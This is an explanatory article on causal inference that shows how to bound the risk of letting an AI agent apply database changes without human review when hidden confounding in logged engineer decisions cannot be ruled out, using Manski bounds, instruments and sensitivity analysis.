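# Bounding the risk of an automated action when hidden confounding cannot be ruled out

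## Why logged outcomes can misstate the risk of an action

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone took an action, as opposed to what tends to go along with it. One use is to judge whether an automated system can safely take an action on its own when the only evidence is a record of how the action went for the people who took it before. Those people chose when to act. If unrecorded reasons influenced both their choices and the outcomes, the harm rate in the record can be far from the rate the system would produce. Statisticians call such a reason a *hidden confounder*. When they cannot rule one out, they can often still calculate an upper limit on the risk.

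A hypothetical company has a log of 10,000 changes to its production database. The changes are alike in everything the log records. Engineers applied 4,000 of them immediately, and 80 of those (2%) caused an outage. They held the other 6,000 for human review, and 240 of those (4%) caused an outage. An AI agent now proposes to apply every such change immediately. The company's safety limit is an outage risk of 5%.

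Engineers' choices about which changes to review may explain why the unreviewed changes caused outages half as often. An engineer who has worked on a database for years can often tell that a change is trivial, perhaps because she remembers that nobody queries that table any more, and she applies it without review. When something about a change bothers her, she asks a colleague to look at it. The log records none of her reasons. The 4,000 unreviewed changes would then be mostly easy ones that would have been fine anyway, and the 6,000 reviewed changes mostly hard ones that caused more outages despite the review. The agent has only the recorded facts, so it would apply easy and hard changes alike without review, and its outage rate could exceed the limit even though the logged rate for unreviewed changes is well below it.

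### Seeing an action and taking it

Every change in the log has two *potential outcomes*, one if it is applied at once and one if it is held for review. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) writes these as $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ and stresses that they are two different variables, only one of which is ever observed for a given case. For the 6,000 reviewed changes, nobody knows what would have happened without the review.

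The *action risk* is the probability that $Y(1)$ is an outage across all 10,000 changes. The 2% in the log measures this probability only among the 4,000 changes that engineers picked.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* notation marks this difference. $P(\text{outage} \mid \text{at once})$ is the outage rate among changes that engineers happened to apply at once. $P(\text{outage} \mid do(\text{at once}))$ is the rate if something outside the usual process, such as an agent, applied every change at once and left the rest of the system as it was. In a survey of causal methods for systems that learn from reward, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write out both quantities with a hidden factor $u$. Fitted to the database, they are:

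$$P(\text{outage} \mid \text{at once}) = \sum_u P(\text{outage} \mid \text{at once}, u)\, P(u \mid \text{at once})$$

$$P(\text{outage} \mid do(\text{at once})) = \sum_u P(\text{outage} \mid \text{at once}, u)\, P(u)$$

Let $u$ be "easy" or "hard". The outage rate for each kind of change is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. The top line weights hard changes by their share of the changes engineers applied at once, and the bottom line weights them by their share of all changes. If engineers held back the hard changes, the top line is too low.

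Logged outcomes can make a harmful action look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an invented drug. Survival was 74% among patients who took the drug and 32% among those who did not, but it would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. The drug helps the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. It looks beneficial in the logged outcomes because physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show, so most of those who take it are people it helps.

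In that example, an analyst could record the symptom. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same symptom status recovers the 25% and the 40% exactly, because the symptom is the only patient characteristic that guided the prescriptions. An analyst can therefore correct for selection if the records include the reasons for it.

Confounding can also make an action look worse than it is. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe illness, so a beneficial treatment is associated with bad outcomes. This kind of error slows the company down somewhat, but making an action look better than it is can lead the company to approve an unsafe one.

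### What makes the logged rate the right one

The *logging policy* is whoever or whatever made the recorded choices, here the engineers and their habits. The *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy took a given action in a given recorded situation. The propensity for applying a change at once is 4,000 out of 10,000, or 0.4.

*Overlap* requires that the logging policy sometimes took each action being evaluated in every recorded situation. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use a strict version, in which the propensity never falls below some fixed positive number. The database log easily meets this condition. If the engineers had reviewed every change of this kind, the log would contain no outcomes for the agent's proposed action.

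Overlap concerns only situations as the log records them. The engineers may have applied 40% of these changes immediately but never one they thought really dangerous, and the log would not show this.

The remaining large assumption is *no hidden confounding*, which Wang and colleagues write as $A \perp Y(a) \mid L$, where $A$ is the action and $L$ is everything on record. It means that among cases that look alike in the records, the action people took is unrelated to how the case would have turned out under either action. Two smaller conditions are also needed. "Applied at once" has to mean the same thing whether the agent or an engineer does it, and one change must not affect how another turns out. The second condition might fail if the agent pushes thousands of changes through in an hour. If all these conditions and overlap hold, the logged outage rate in each recorded situation equals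 the action risk there, and the action risk for the 10,000 changes would be 2%.

Anyone can check overlap by counting. Nobody can check the absence of hidden confounding that way.

### Two worlds with the same log

In a first hypothetical case, the "rota world", whether a change is applied immediately or held for review depends only on which engineer is on duty. Some engineers apply every change immediately and others hold every change. Any change has a 2% chance of causing an outage if applied immediately and a 4% chance if held. The risk is higher after a wait because the database has changed in the meantime and the proposed change no longer quite fits.

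In the triage example, 4,400 of the changes are easy and 5,600 are hard. Easy changes never cause outages, but hard ones cause an outage 10% of the time if applied without review and 5% of the time after review. Engineers can tell the two kinds apart fairly well, and they apply 3,200 of the easy changes and 800 of the hard ones without review.

| | Rota world | Triage world |
|---|---|---|
| Applied at once | 4,000 changes, 80 outages | 3,200 easy, no outages; 800 hard, 80 outages |
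| Held for review | 6,000 changes, 240 outages | 1,200 easy, no outages; 4,800 hard, 240 outages |
| Outage rates in the log | 2% at once, 4% reviewed | 2% at once, 4% reviewed |
| Risk if every change goes in at once | 2% | 5.6% |
| Risk if every change gets a review | 4% | 2.8% |

The log doesn't record whether a change was easy or hard, so both worlds produce the same log. Skipping review halves outages in the rota world but doubles them in the triage world, where the agent's proposal exceeds the 5% limit. The two formulas give different results only because of their weights. Hard changes are 20% of those that engineers applied at once, which gives 20% of 10%, or 2%, but they are 56% of all changes, which gives 5.6%.

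Any statistical test for hidden confounding that uses only this log is a calculation on the recorded columns. Both worlds generate those columns with the same probabilities, so the test must give a positive result equally often in both, although only the triage world has a hidden confounder. Many readers will reasonably find the triage world more believable, but that judgment rests on what they know about engineers and would be just as reasonable before anyone opened the log.

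The problem does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", observational data leave some questions about interventions undetermined. Ibeling and Icard (2021) conclude in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that assumptions strong enough to close such gaps are "statistically unverifiable in principle". The theorem they prove in detail concerns the step from experimental results to claims about what would have happened in a case had things gone differently. The database problem concerns the step before that, from observational data to the effects of interventions, and the two worlds above are enough to show that the gap exists there.

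### Why a longer log does not help

The 2% figure is uncertain in two ways. *Sampling uncertainty* comes from the limited number of records. With 80 outages in 4,000 changes, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. If the log were a hundred times longer and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to 1.96% to 2.04%.

*Identification uncertainty* is the uncertainty that would remain even if the log were infinitely long. With such a log, the company would know that exactly 2% of the changes its engineers applied at once caused outages, but not whether the action risk was 2% or 5.6%. Standard error bars cover only sampling uncertainty. A long log can therefore mislead, because people tend to trust a very narrow interval around 2% more than a wide one, even though the triage world is equally consistent with both.

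Randomized data would distinguish the two worlds. If the company tossed a coin to decide whether to review each new change, hard changes would turn up among the unreviewed ones in their true proportion, and the outage rate there would settle near 2% or near 5.6%. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*. In one test, an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. Each time it proposes to use a tool, for instance to write to the order database, a coin toss decides whether a second AI model reviews the proposal first. The propensity is one half by design, so no hidden factor can have influenced which proposals were reviewed. For the weaker of two agents, review raised the rate of completed tasks for both reads and writes, with a clear gain for order cancellations and an inconclusive result for payment changes. They note that ordinary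 records of agents at work cannot identify such effects by themselves. On a live database, though, a skipped review may cause an outage rather than just a failed test, so people go back to the logs.

### Agents that learn from records of human decisions

An automated agent usually replaces people who knew more than the records show. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) models the existing policy as depending on both recorded and unrecorded factors, and the proposed policy as depending only on recorded ones. The outcomes used to justify the agent therefore come from decisions that were partly based on information the agent does not have.

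In some fields, outcomes are also missing for everyone who received one of the two possible decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it made the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rambachan and colleagues note that judges and loan applicants act on private information, so released defendants and actual borrowers may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. Using personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, they built default predictions under different assumptions about that private information. Changing the assumptions considerably changed which applicants were predicted to be low-risk, enough to affect who would get credit.

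Training an agent on such records builds the error into its behaviour. If the company rewarded an agent for low outage rates, as estimated from the log, the agent would learn to skip review in both the triage world and the rota world.

RADAR, a system at Meta that automatically reviews low-risk code changes and can put them into production with no human review, is the nearest real counterpart to the database example. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and that these caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Much of that gap must come from selection, since RADAR is designed to pick out safe changes. Most of the selection uses recorded information, such as a risk score for each change, but some does not, because an engineer whose change has passed can still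 wait for a human reviewer, and a human can reject an approved change from a bot before it goes in. Adams and colleagues say the comparison is "not a causal estimate" and list unobserved confounding among its weaknesses. The figure is good evidence about the changes RADAR let through under its own rules, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if it let through the rest.

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 33,596 code contributions by five AI coding agents, shows how far an estimate can move as analysts account for more of the selection. Projects accepted 53.8% of contributions with a human co-author and 79.8% of those without, which makes human help look harmful. Within individual agents the difference reversed, and for the agent Devin the acceptance rate was 33.5 percentage points higher for co-authored work. When the researchers compared contributions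 within the same project, that advantage fell to 1.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both corrections used recorded information, but the researchers suspect that an unrecorded factor also matters, because developers may put effort only into contributions they already think worthwhile. The data could not show whether the corrections were sufficient.

Having an AI model do the analysis does not yet solve this problem. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data analysis, includes questions that the available data cannot answer. Even models that got nearly every answerable question right declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

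A company that cannot randomise the action or confirm why its engineers chose it can still calculate the lowest and highest action risk consistent with the log, without assuming anything about hidden causes. Alternatively, it can calculate how strongly a hidden cause would have to affect both the engineers' choices and the outages before the action risk could exceed 5%.

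## Stating the safety claim before computing a bound

When someone at the company says it is safe for the agent to apply every change immediately, they could be making any of four claims. The potential outcomes are $Y(1)$ if a change is applied immediately and $Y(0)$ if it is held for review, where 1 means an outage and 0 means no outage. $Y$ is what actually happened under the engineers' own choices, and $L(1)$ is the minutes of downtime a change would cause if applied immediately.

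| Claim | In symbols | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| A. The action risk is below a fixed limit | $P(Y(1)=1) < 0.05$ | Applying all 10,000 changes at once would cause fewer than 500 outages |
| B. The agent does no worse than present practice | $P(Y(1)=1) \le P(Y=1) = 0.032$ | It would cause at most 320 outages |
| C. Few changes fail that would otherwise have gone well | $P(Y(0)=0,\ Y(1)=1) < 0.01$ | Fewer than 100 changes would cause an outage at once but not after review |
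| D. The loss in the next case stays under a limit | $P(L(1) \le 30) \ge 0.99$ | The next change has at least a 99% chance of causing 30 minutes of downtime or less |

The limits in C and D are as hypothetical as the 5%.

Claims A and B set different limits on the number of outages among the 6,000 held changes. Engineers applied the other 4,000 changes at once, causing 80 outages, and the agent would have done the same. Claim A therefore allows just under 420 outages among the held changes, or 7%, while claim B allows only 240, or 4%. If 5% of the held changes would have caused outages without review, the total for all changes would be 380 outages. The agent would then meet the company's limit but cause more outages than the engineers do now. Claim B has the smaller margin, so weaker hidden confounding is enough to overturn it.

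### Comparing the agent with the engineers

Present practice is the *baseline policy* in claim B. Its outage rate needs no causal assumption, because the 320 outages really happened. Subtracting it from the action risk gives

$$P(Y(1)=1) - P(Y=1) = 0.6 \times \big[P(Y(1)=1 \mid \text{held}) - 0.04\big].$$

The 4,000 changes that both the engineers and the agent would apply immediately no longer affect Claim B. Its only remaining unknown is how many of the 6,000 held changes would have failed without review.

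*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* generalizes this subtraction. Wherever two policies act alike, they get the same outcome, so uncertainty about that outcome cancels in the comparison. In the database example, this simplifies the problem but doesn't narrow the answer, because the log already contains the outcomes of the 4,000 changes.

The method helps more when nobody knows the outcomes of the cases that both policies treat alike. Suppose a bank lent to 40 of 100 loan applicants, of whom 36 repaid, and a proposed model would lend to the same 40 and 10 more. A decision is correct if the bank lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. Nobody knows how many of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted, so each policy could have made anywhere from 36 to 96 correct decisions. But the model is at most 10 decisions better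 or worse than the bank's policy, because each person has a single outcome, so the 50 people whom both policies refuse add the same number of correct decisions to each total. Subtracting one range from the other gives a wider range, from 60 decisions worse to 60 better, because it lets those 50 people default when the analyst scores one policy and repay when she scores the other.

The method's gain depends on what the bank measures. If the bank compares the policies only by the share of borrowers who repay, the calculation excludes applicants whom both policies refuse, and the method gives no improvement.

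The same paper applies the method to synthetic records based on those of about 48,000 patients whom doctors had considered for a care programme. The doctors had combined an algorithm's risk score with their own judgement, and the question was whether the algorithm alone would decide better whom to leave out. Calculating a separate range for each policy gave a conclusive comparison only for patients aged 65 and over. When the range was calculated directly for the difference between the policies, the algorithm alone performed worse in every group examined except White patients under 65. Both calculations assumed a limit on hidden confounding.

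### Changes that would have gone well

An agent could cause fewer outages overall than the engineers and still break some changes that a review would have saved. Kallus (*What's the Harm?*, 2022) calls the share of such cases the *fraction negatively affected*. Medical researchers also call it the treatment harm rate, and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) traces the simplest bounds on it to work by Gadbury and colleagues in 2004.

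Suppose that the 2% and 4% came from a randomised trial and not from the engineers' log. Out of 10,000 changes, 200 would fail if applied at once and 400 would fail after review. Perhaps the 200 are all among the 400, in which case skipping review harms no change and rescues 200. Or perhaps the two sets don't overlap at all, and skipping review breaks 200 changes that would have been fine and rescues 400 others. Either way there are 200 fewer outages. The share harmed lies between 0% and 2%, and the general formula is

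$$\max\{0,\ P(Y(1)=1)-P(Y(0)=1)\} \ \le\ P(Y(0)=0,\,Y(1)=1)\ \le\ \min\{P(Y(1)=1),\ P(Y(0)=0)\}.$$

A larger trial would not narrow this range. Each change in a trial is either reviewed or not, so the trial measures the two failure rates but not how often the same change would fail both ways. Kallus proves that data can determine the fraction exactly only in degenerate cases, for instance when all cases that look alike in the records would have the same outcome under one of the actions. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) explains that combining a trial with a log of people's own choices does not generally determine it either. So even if the company knew it was in the rota world, where the true rates are 2% and 4%, it could not say whether claim C held. In the triage world the rates are 5.6% and 2.8%, so at least 2.8% of changes would be harmed and claim C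 would fail.

Recorded information about the cases can narrow the range. Kallus used data from an experiment with unemployed people in France to study a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run job counselling. On average, the switch slightly raised the chance of finding work within six months, and the two overall rates alone were consistent with it harming nobody. Once he used the participants' recorded characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero. Some kinds of participant did worse on average under public counselling, so the switch must harm some of them.

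Another way to narrow the range is to assume something about how the two outcomes are correlated. A change that is risky without review is probably risky with it too. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the two outcomes are not negatively correlated, the upper limit falls to $P(Y(0)=0)\,P(Y(1)=1)$. Here that is 96% of 2%, or 1.92%, which is hardly an improvement, because almost every change would get through review safely.

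The real log did not come from a trial, so it supports a much weaker conclusion without an assumption about hidden confounding. A harmed change must be one of the 80 that failed when applied at once or one of the 5,760 that went well after review, so the share harmed could be as high as 58.4%. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, narrows this kind of range by having the analyst state the highest and lowest risk that any hidden group could have under each action. In his invented medical example, the upper limit on the share harmed falls from 22% to 18%.

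Statisticians disagree about whether anyone should base decisions on such a fraction. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare a game that kills one player in six with a game that kills one in seven. If the outcomes are independent, 5 in 42 players would survive the first game but die in the safer one, and 6 in 42 would die in the first but survive the safer one. A rule that counts each death caused by switching twice as heavily as each life saved would, absurdly, keep players in the more dangerous game. They argue that the mistake is treating the spin of a cylinder as a fixed trait of the player. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions. Switching antidotes does sacrifice particular people, and a doctor might reasonably give those deaths extra weight.

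*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the extra weight by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. About 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest under cash bail and 83% if released. A judge who preferred release despite the lower rate would not seem absurd, because bail is itself a burden.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, find a different problem when there are more than two options. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment, so the pairwise comparisons form a cycle and no option is best. This can't happen with a yes-or-no outcome if harms and benefits count equally. The company could face such a cycle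 if it graded outages by severity and added a third option, such as review by an AI model.

For database outages, claims A and B probably matter more than claim C, because the same company is harmed whichever change fails. Claim C becomes more important when each case is a person who could fairly object to being the one harmed.

### The loss in the next case

Claims A to C treat every outage as equally bad. If the log also recorded downtime, the company could ask how bad the next change might be. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, compute a limit $\ell_\alpha$ from logged data such that

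$$P(L_{n+1} \le \ell_\alpha) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $L_{n+1}$ is the loss in a new case under the proposed policy and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. Claim D holds if the limit for $\alpha = 0.01$ comes out at 30 minutes or less.

The method reweights each record by the number of changes it stands for. Engineers applied 40% of the changes at once, so with no hidden confounding each of those 4,000 records stands for 2.5 changes. The analyst then states the largest factor by which a hidden confounder may change the odds of applying a change at once, relative to the odds given the records alone. This factor is usually written Λ, though Ek and colleagues use Γ. If Λ is 2, a record may stand for as few as 1.75 changes or as many as 4. To test a candidate limit, the method gives the highest weight to records with losses above it and the lowest weight to the rest. It raises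 the limit until enough of the weight lies at or below it. The analyst sets aside part of the data to allow for the unknown weight of the new case.

The guarantee holds for a finite log, but only if the stated Λ is large enough and the new case comes from the same population as the logged ones. It is an average over possible logs and new cases. If many companies each computed a 99% limit from their own log, then on average, the next change would stay within the limit at 99% or more of them. Particular kinds of change could exceed it far more often. *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (Vovk and Wang, 2026) also gives finite-sample guarantees for predictions about interventions, but only when the confounder is recorded.

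In simulations where the true factor was 2, Ek and colleagues found that limits computed with a factor of 2 or 3 held, while limits that assumed no hidden confounding failed. With a factor of 3, the limits were much too cautious, even with four times as much data.

They also applied the method to a US health survey of 1,107 people, to estimate blood mercury if everyone ate a lot of fish. Women would average about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guidance value of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But the method could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8 if there were no hidden confounding, and only about 50% with a factor of 3. For a diet with little fish, the figure was about 95% in both cases. The 50% figure means the data cannot rule out that half of the women would exceed the guidance value, not that half would. A company that looked only at average downtime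 could miss a similar problem.

### Subgroups, thresholds and timing

An average can also hide a high-risk group. An action risk of 4% meets claim A, but it could be 2% for 9,000 ordinary changes and 22% for 1,000 changes to the payments tables. A company that cares about this should require $P(Y(1)=1 \mid X=x) < 0.05$ for every recorded type of change $x$. This claim is harder to support, especially for types that engineers rarely applied immediately. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* shows in simulations that the width of the range from hidden confounding depends on how often the old policy acted in a group, not on the group's size. A small group in which the policy acted often had a narrower range than the whole population.

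The worst-affected cases may not form a recorded group. Kallus shows how to bound the average effect on them from the overall average effect and the fraction of cases negatively affected. If the 2% and 4% were trial results, skipping review could harm up to 200 changes, and all of them could be among the worst-affected 500. The outage rate among those 500 would then rise by 40 percentage points.

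The limit has to come from outside the log. For mercury it came from medical guidance, which allows 20 micrograms per litre for women of 50 and over, so the same blood level can be acceptable for one woman and too high for another. The company could base its limit on engineers' time. If a review takes one hour and an outage takes 50, then skipping 6,000 reviews saves as much time as 120 extra outages would use. Adding those to the present 320 gives 440, so the limit would be 4.4%, not 5%. If the company also counted the harm to its customers, the limit would be even lower.

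The company should settle all this before anyone sees a bound. Suppose the analysis shows that the action risk is at most 4.5%. This supports claim A at 5%, but not claim A at 4.4% or claim B. A team that wants to launch the agent will be tempted to report only the claim that passed, which would be accurate but misleading.

Choosing the claim late can also invalidate the statistics. A 95% confidence level applies to a claim chosen without looking at the results. If the team checks 20 types of change and reports only the safest-looking one, the chance that the reported claim is wrong is higher than 5%. Similarly, the guarantee behind claim D holds for an $\alpha$ fixed in advance, not for one the team picks because its limit falls under 30 minutes.

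The same temptation applies to Λ. Ek and colleagues recommend computing limits for a range of values, up to the largest that still gives an informative answer. This is a good way to show how much the answer depends on the assumption, but a team that then calls the largest passing value "plausible" has chosen the assumption to fit the result. If the company later decides that 5% was the wrong limit, it can revise the limit, but it should say so and test the new claim on changes logged after that decision.

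## What the logs imply with no assumption about hidden causes

Whichever claim the company chooses, it does not know how the 6,000 held changes would have gone without review. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how much an analyst can conclude without assuming anything about such unobserved outcomes. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, explains the method. The analyst splits the quantity she wants to know into observed and unobserved parts, then gives the unobserved part its most extreme possible values.

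Engineers either applied a change at once or held it, so the action risk is a weighted average over the two groups:

$$P(Y(1)=1) = P(Y(1)=1 \mid \text{applied})\,P(\text{applied}) + P(Y(1)=1 \mid \text{held})\,P(\text{held}).$$

The log supplies three of the four numbers on the right. Among the applied changes, $Y(1)$ is simply what happened, so its rate is 2%, and the two groups make up 40% and 60% of the total. Writing $q$ for the missing number, the share of held changes that would have failed without review, gives

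$$P(Y(1)=1) = 0.02 \times 0.4 + q \times 0.6 = 0.008 + 0.6\,q.$$

Since $q$ is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, and these two extremes give the *Manski bounds* on the outage rate if every change were applied at once. The rate would be 0.8% if every held change would have gone well, leaving the 80 outages already in the log, and 60.8%, or 6,080 outages, if every held change would have failed.

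The bounds are also sharp. The log would be the same however many of the 6,000 held changes would have failed without review, so the log alone cannot exclude any value between the bounds. The range contains both the 2% of the rota world and the 5.6% of the triage world. It settles neither claim A, which needs $q$ below 7%, nor claim B, which needs $q$ to be at most 4%.

The same calculation for reviewing every change gives a risk between 2.4% and 42.4%. Compared with reviewing every change, skipping review for every change could therefore lower the outage risk by as much as 41.6 percentage points or raise it by as much as 58.4. For yes-or-no outcomes, the range for this difference is always exactly 100 points wide and includes zero, so a log alone can never establish which of two actions is safer across all cases.

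### Why the range is so wide

The width of the range for one action is the share of cases in which people did not take it, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. Here that is 60% times 1, or 60 percentage points. The width does not depend on sample size, so a longer log with the same share would not narrow the range.

Recording more facts about each change would not narrow the overall range either. Each type of change would get its own range, as wide as the share of that type that engineers held. Averaged over all changes, those widths would still be 60 points. But some types could have narrow ranges. Suppose the company has a separate log of 1,000 index additions, of which engineers applied 980 at once, with 10 outages, and held 20. Even if all 20 would have caused outages, the risk would be only 3%. The company could let the agent apply index additions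 without knowing how engineers chose which ones to hold.

The upper bound on the failure rate is low only in the rare cases where engineers held back very few changes, which are also the cases where an agent would change least. For example, if 2% of the applied changes fail, the bound stays under 5% only when engineers held back no more than about 3% of all proposed changes.

The lower end can also show that an action is unsafe. If the 4,000 applied changes had caused 500 outages, the action risk would be at least 5%, and claim A would be false regardless of the engineers' reasoning.

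The calculation also needs a worst possible outcome. If we are measuring whether an outage happens, the worst outcome is an outage. Downtime has no natural maximum, and unless we assume one, the held changes could have caused any amount of downtime, so we can't get an upper limit on average downtime from the log.

### Narrowing the range

To narrow the range, the company has to add information or make a further assumption about its engineers. The figures below for the duty teams and the experiment are invented, and both are consistent with the triage world, where the true risk is 5.6%.

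| What the analyst adds | Range for the action risk | What she has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% to 60.8% | Nothing about the engineers' reasons |
| Which of two teams was on duty | 1.6% to 41.6% | The teams received the same mix of changes and affected outages only by applying or holding them |
| Review never causes an outage | 3.2% to 60.8% | Neither the review nor the wait can break a change that would have worked |
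| Held changes were at least as risky as applied ones | 2% to 60.8% | Engineers' worries were right on average, or at least not backwards |
| Held changes were no riskier than applied ones | 0.8% to 2% | Engineers' worries carried no information, or were backwards |
| An experiment on 4,500 of the held changes | 4.1% to 19.1% | The experiment was properly random and covered the same kind of changes |

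The duty team is an *instrument*, something that influences which action people take but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose two teams each received 5,000 changes. The quick team applied 3,000 at once, with 80 outages, and held 2,000, with 100 outages. The cautious team applied 1,000, with no outages, and held 4,000, with 140. Manski's calculation gives 1.6% to 41.6% from the quick team's records and 0% to 80% from the cautious team's. If the teams received the same mix of changes, the risk is the same for both, so it must lie in both ranges.

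In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found how to work out everything an instrument implies when all the variables are yes-or-no, by sorting cases into types. A change can respond to the duty team in four ways: both teams would apply it, neither would, only the quick team would, or only the cautious team would. It can also respond to the action in four ways, for instance by failing only when applied at once. That makes 16 types, whose shares are unknown. Each rate in the log is a sum of some of these shares, and so is the action risk. A *linear programme*, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum under such constraints, then finds the highest and lowest action risk that fit the log. The highest here is 41.6%, which occurs if every change that even the quick team held would have failed. In this example the programme's range is no narrower than the quick team's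 own range, but with other data it can be narrower than the overlap of the teams' separate ranges.

The duty records also contain evidence of selection. In the rota world, any change applied at once has a 2% chance of failing, so the 1,000 that the cautious team applied at once should have caused about 20 outages, but they caused none. If the teams received the same mix of changes, the engineers must have been selecting which ones to apply at once. But if the cautious team works at weekends, when fewer people use the database, the instrument is invalid, and neither this evidence nor the narrower range can be relied on. The assumptions the analyst needs also depend on the method. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* contrasts Manski's version, which requires only that average outcomes do not depend on the instrument, with a stronger version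 by James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil, which also assumes a model of how people choose.

A *monotonicity* assumption specifies only the direction of an effect. If review never causes an outage, then the 240 held changes that failed after review would also have failed without it, so the agent would cause at least 320 outages. This raises the lower end to 3.2% and does not change the upper end. The assumption is false in the rota world, where waiting makes changes go stale and the true risk is 2%, below the new lower end.

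Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, had more success with assumptions of this kind. They studied how schooling affects wages, using a test score as a *monotone instrument*. An ordinary instrument would require people with different scores to earn the same on average, given the same schooling, but they assumed only that people with higher scores would earn at least as much. This assumption alone narrowed the range little. The range became fairly tight once they also assumed that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage and that people who get more schooling would on average earn at least as much as others even with the same schooling. Under those assumptions, selection exaggerates the benefit of schooling, so the observed wage gap is an upper limit on that benefit. In the database, selection probably runs the other way,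 because riskier changes are more likely to be reviewed. The log would then understate the harm of skipping review, so the same reasoning gives only a lower limit on that harm.

Claim A would follow if held changes were no riskier than applied ones. Under that assumption, at most 2% of the held changes would have failed without review. But if review never causes outages, at least 4% would have, so this log rules out the two assumptions jointly. *Manski Bounds*, a set of teaching notes, points out that data can refute a pair of monotonicity assumptions in this way. Anyone who assumes that held changes were no riskier must therefore accept that reviewing or waiting causes outages.

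A limited experiment lowers the upper end of the range without any assumption about how the engineers make decisions. Suppose they randomly decide whether to apply changes like 4,500 of those they held, but refuse to do so for changes like the other 1,500, which worry them most. In the triage world, they would learn that about 330 of the 4,500 would fail if applied at once. Adding the 80 outages in the log gives 410 failures, or 4.1% of all changes. The untested 1,500 could add between 0 and 15 percentage points. The range is now a quarter as wide, though the untested changes are probably the most dangerous ones.

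Experiments often record less about each case than logs do. *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) combines a log that records two characteristics of each case with trials that each record only one. Its worked example bounds the probability that a case has both characteristics and would turn out well under a given action. The true value is 0.81. The log alone gives a lower bound of 0.405, and a single trial alone gives a lower bound of 0 because it doesn't record which cases have both characteristics. Together they give a lower bound of 0.765, because the trial shows that 81% of cases have the first characteristic and would turn out well under the action, and the log shows that at most 4.5% of all cases could fit that description but lack the second characteristic. Adding a second trial raises the lower bound to 0.805.

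Results were weaker on real data. Joshi and colleagues took records from a large trial of aspirin for stroke, built selection into them and hid whether patients had been conscious. The treatment rules they learned did better than the rule that had produced the records, but adding the trial-based bounds to the log-only bound improved the learned rules very little.

### Bounds for continuous actions and from new methods

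Because Manski's range is sharp, no algorithm can shrink it without another assumption. *Partial Identification*, an online tutorial, shows this for the effect of a training programme. An automated solver returned exactly Manski's range, from −0.298 to 0.702. The range shrank by 32% only with an added assumption that capped the *entropy* of the hidden confounder, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

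Some actions are quantities, such as the speed at which a database change rewrites rows. Hardly any past change ran at exactly the proposed speed, so Manski's calculation gives a range that covers almost every possible average outcome. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) narrows the range by assuming a bounded outcome and two limits on how abruptly things change. One limits how fast the average outcome can vary with the action. For example, suppose that changes run at 130 rows per second failed 3% of the time, and that their risk of failure moves by at most 0.05 percentage points when the speed differs by one row per second. At 100 rows per second, those changes would have failed between 1.5% and 4.5% of the time.

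The other limit, on selection, is that a hidden confounder's influence on which action people take cannot change abruptly between similar actions. Changes run at similar speeds are therefore similar in hidden ways too. Zhang combines the two limits across every recorded level of the action, which gives sharp bounds. An earlier method used only two reference points, and its bounds were too loose. Zhang's bounds also cover actions nobody has taken. But the analyst has to choose both limits in advance and cannot use the records to check whether they are right.

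Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, aim to avoid such choices. They prove that the propensity alone limits how far the distribution of outcomes in the records can be from the distribution if everyone took the action. Measured by total variation, the limit is 1 minus the propensity. In the database that is 0.6, so the action risk is at most 60 percentage points above the logged 2%, or 62%. This is slightly looser than Manski's bound of 60.8%.

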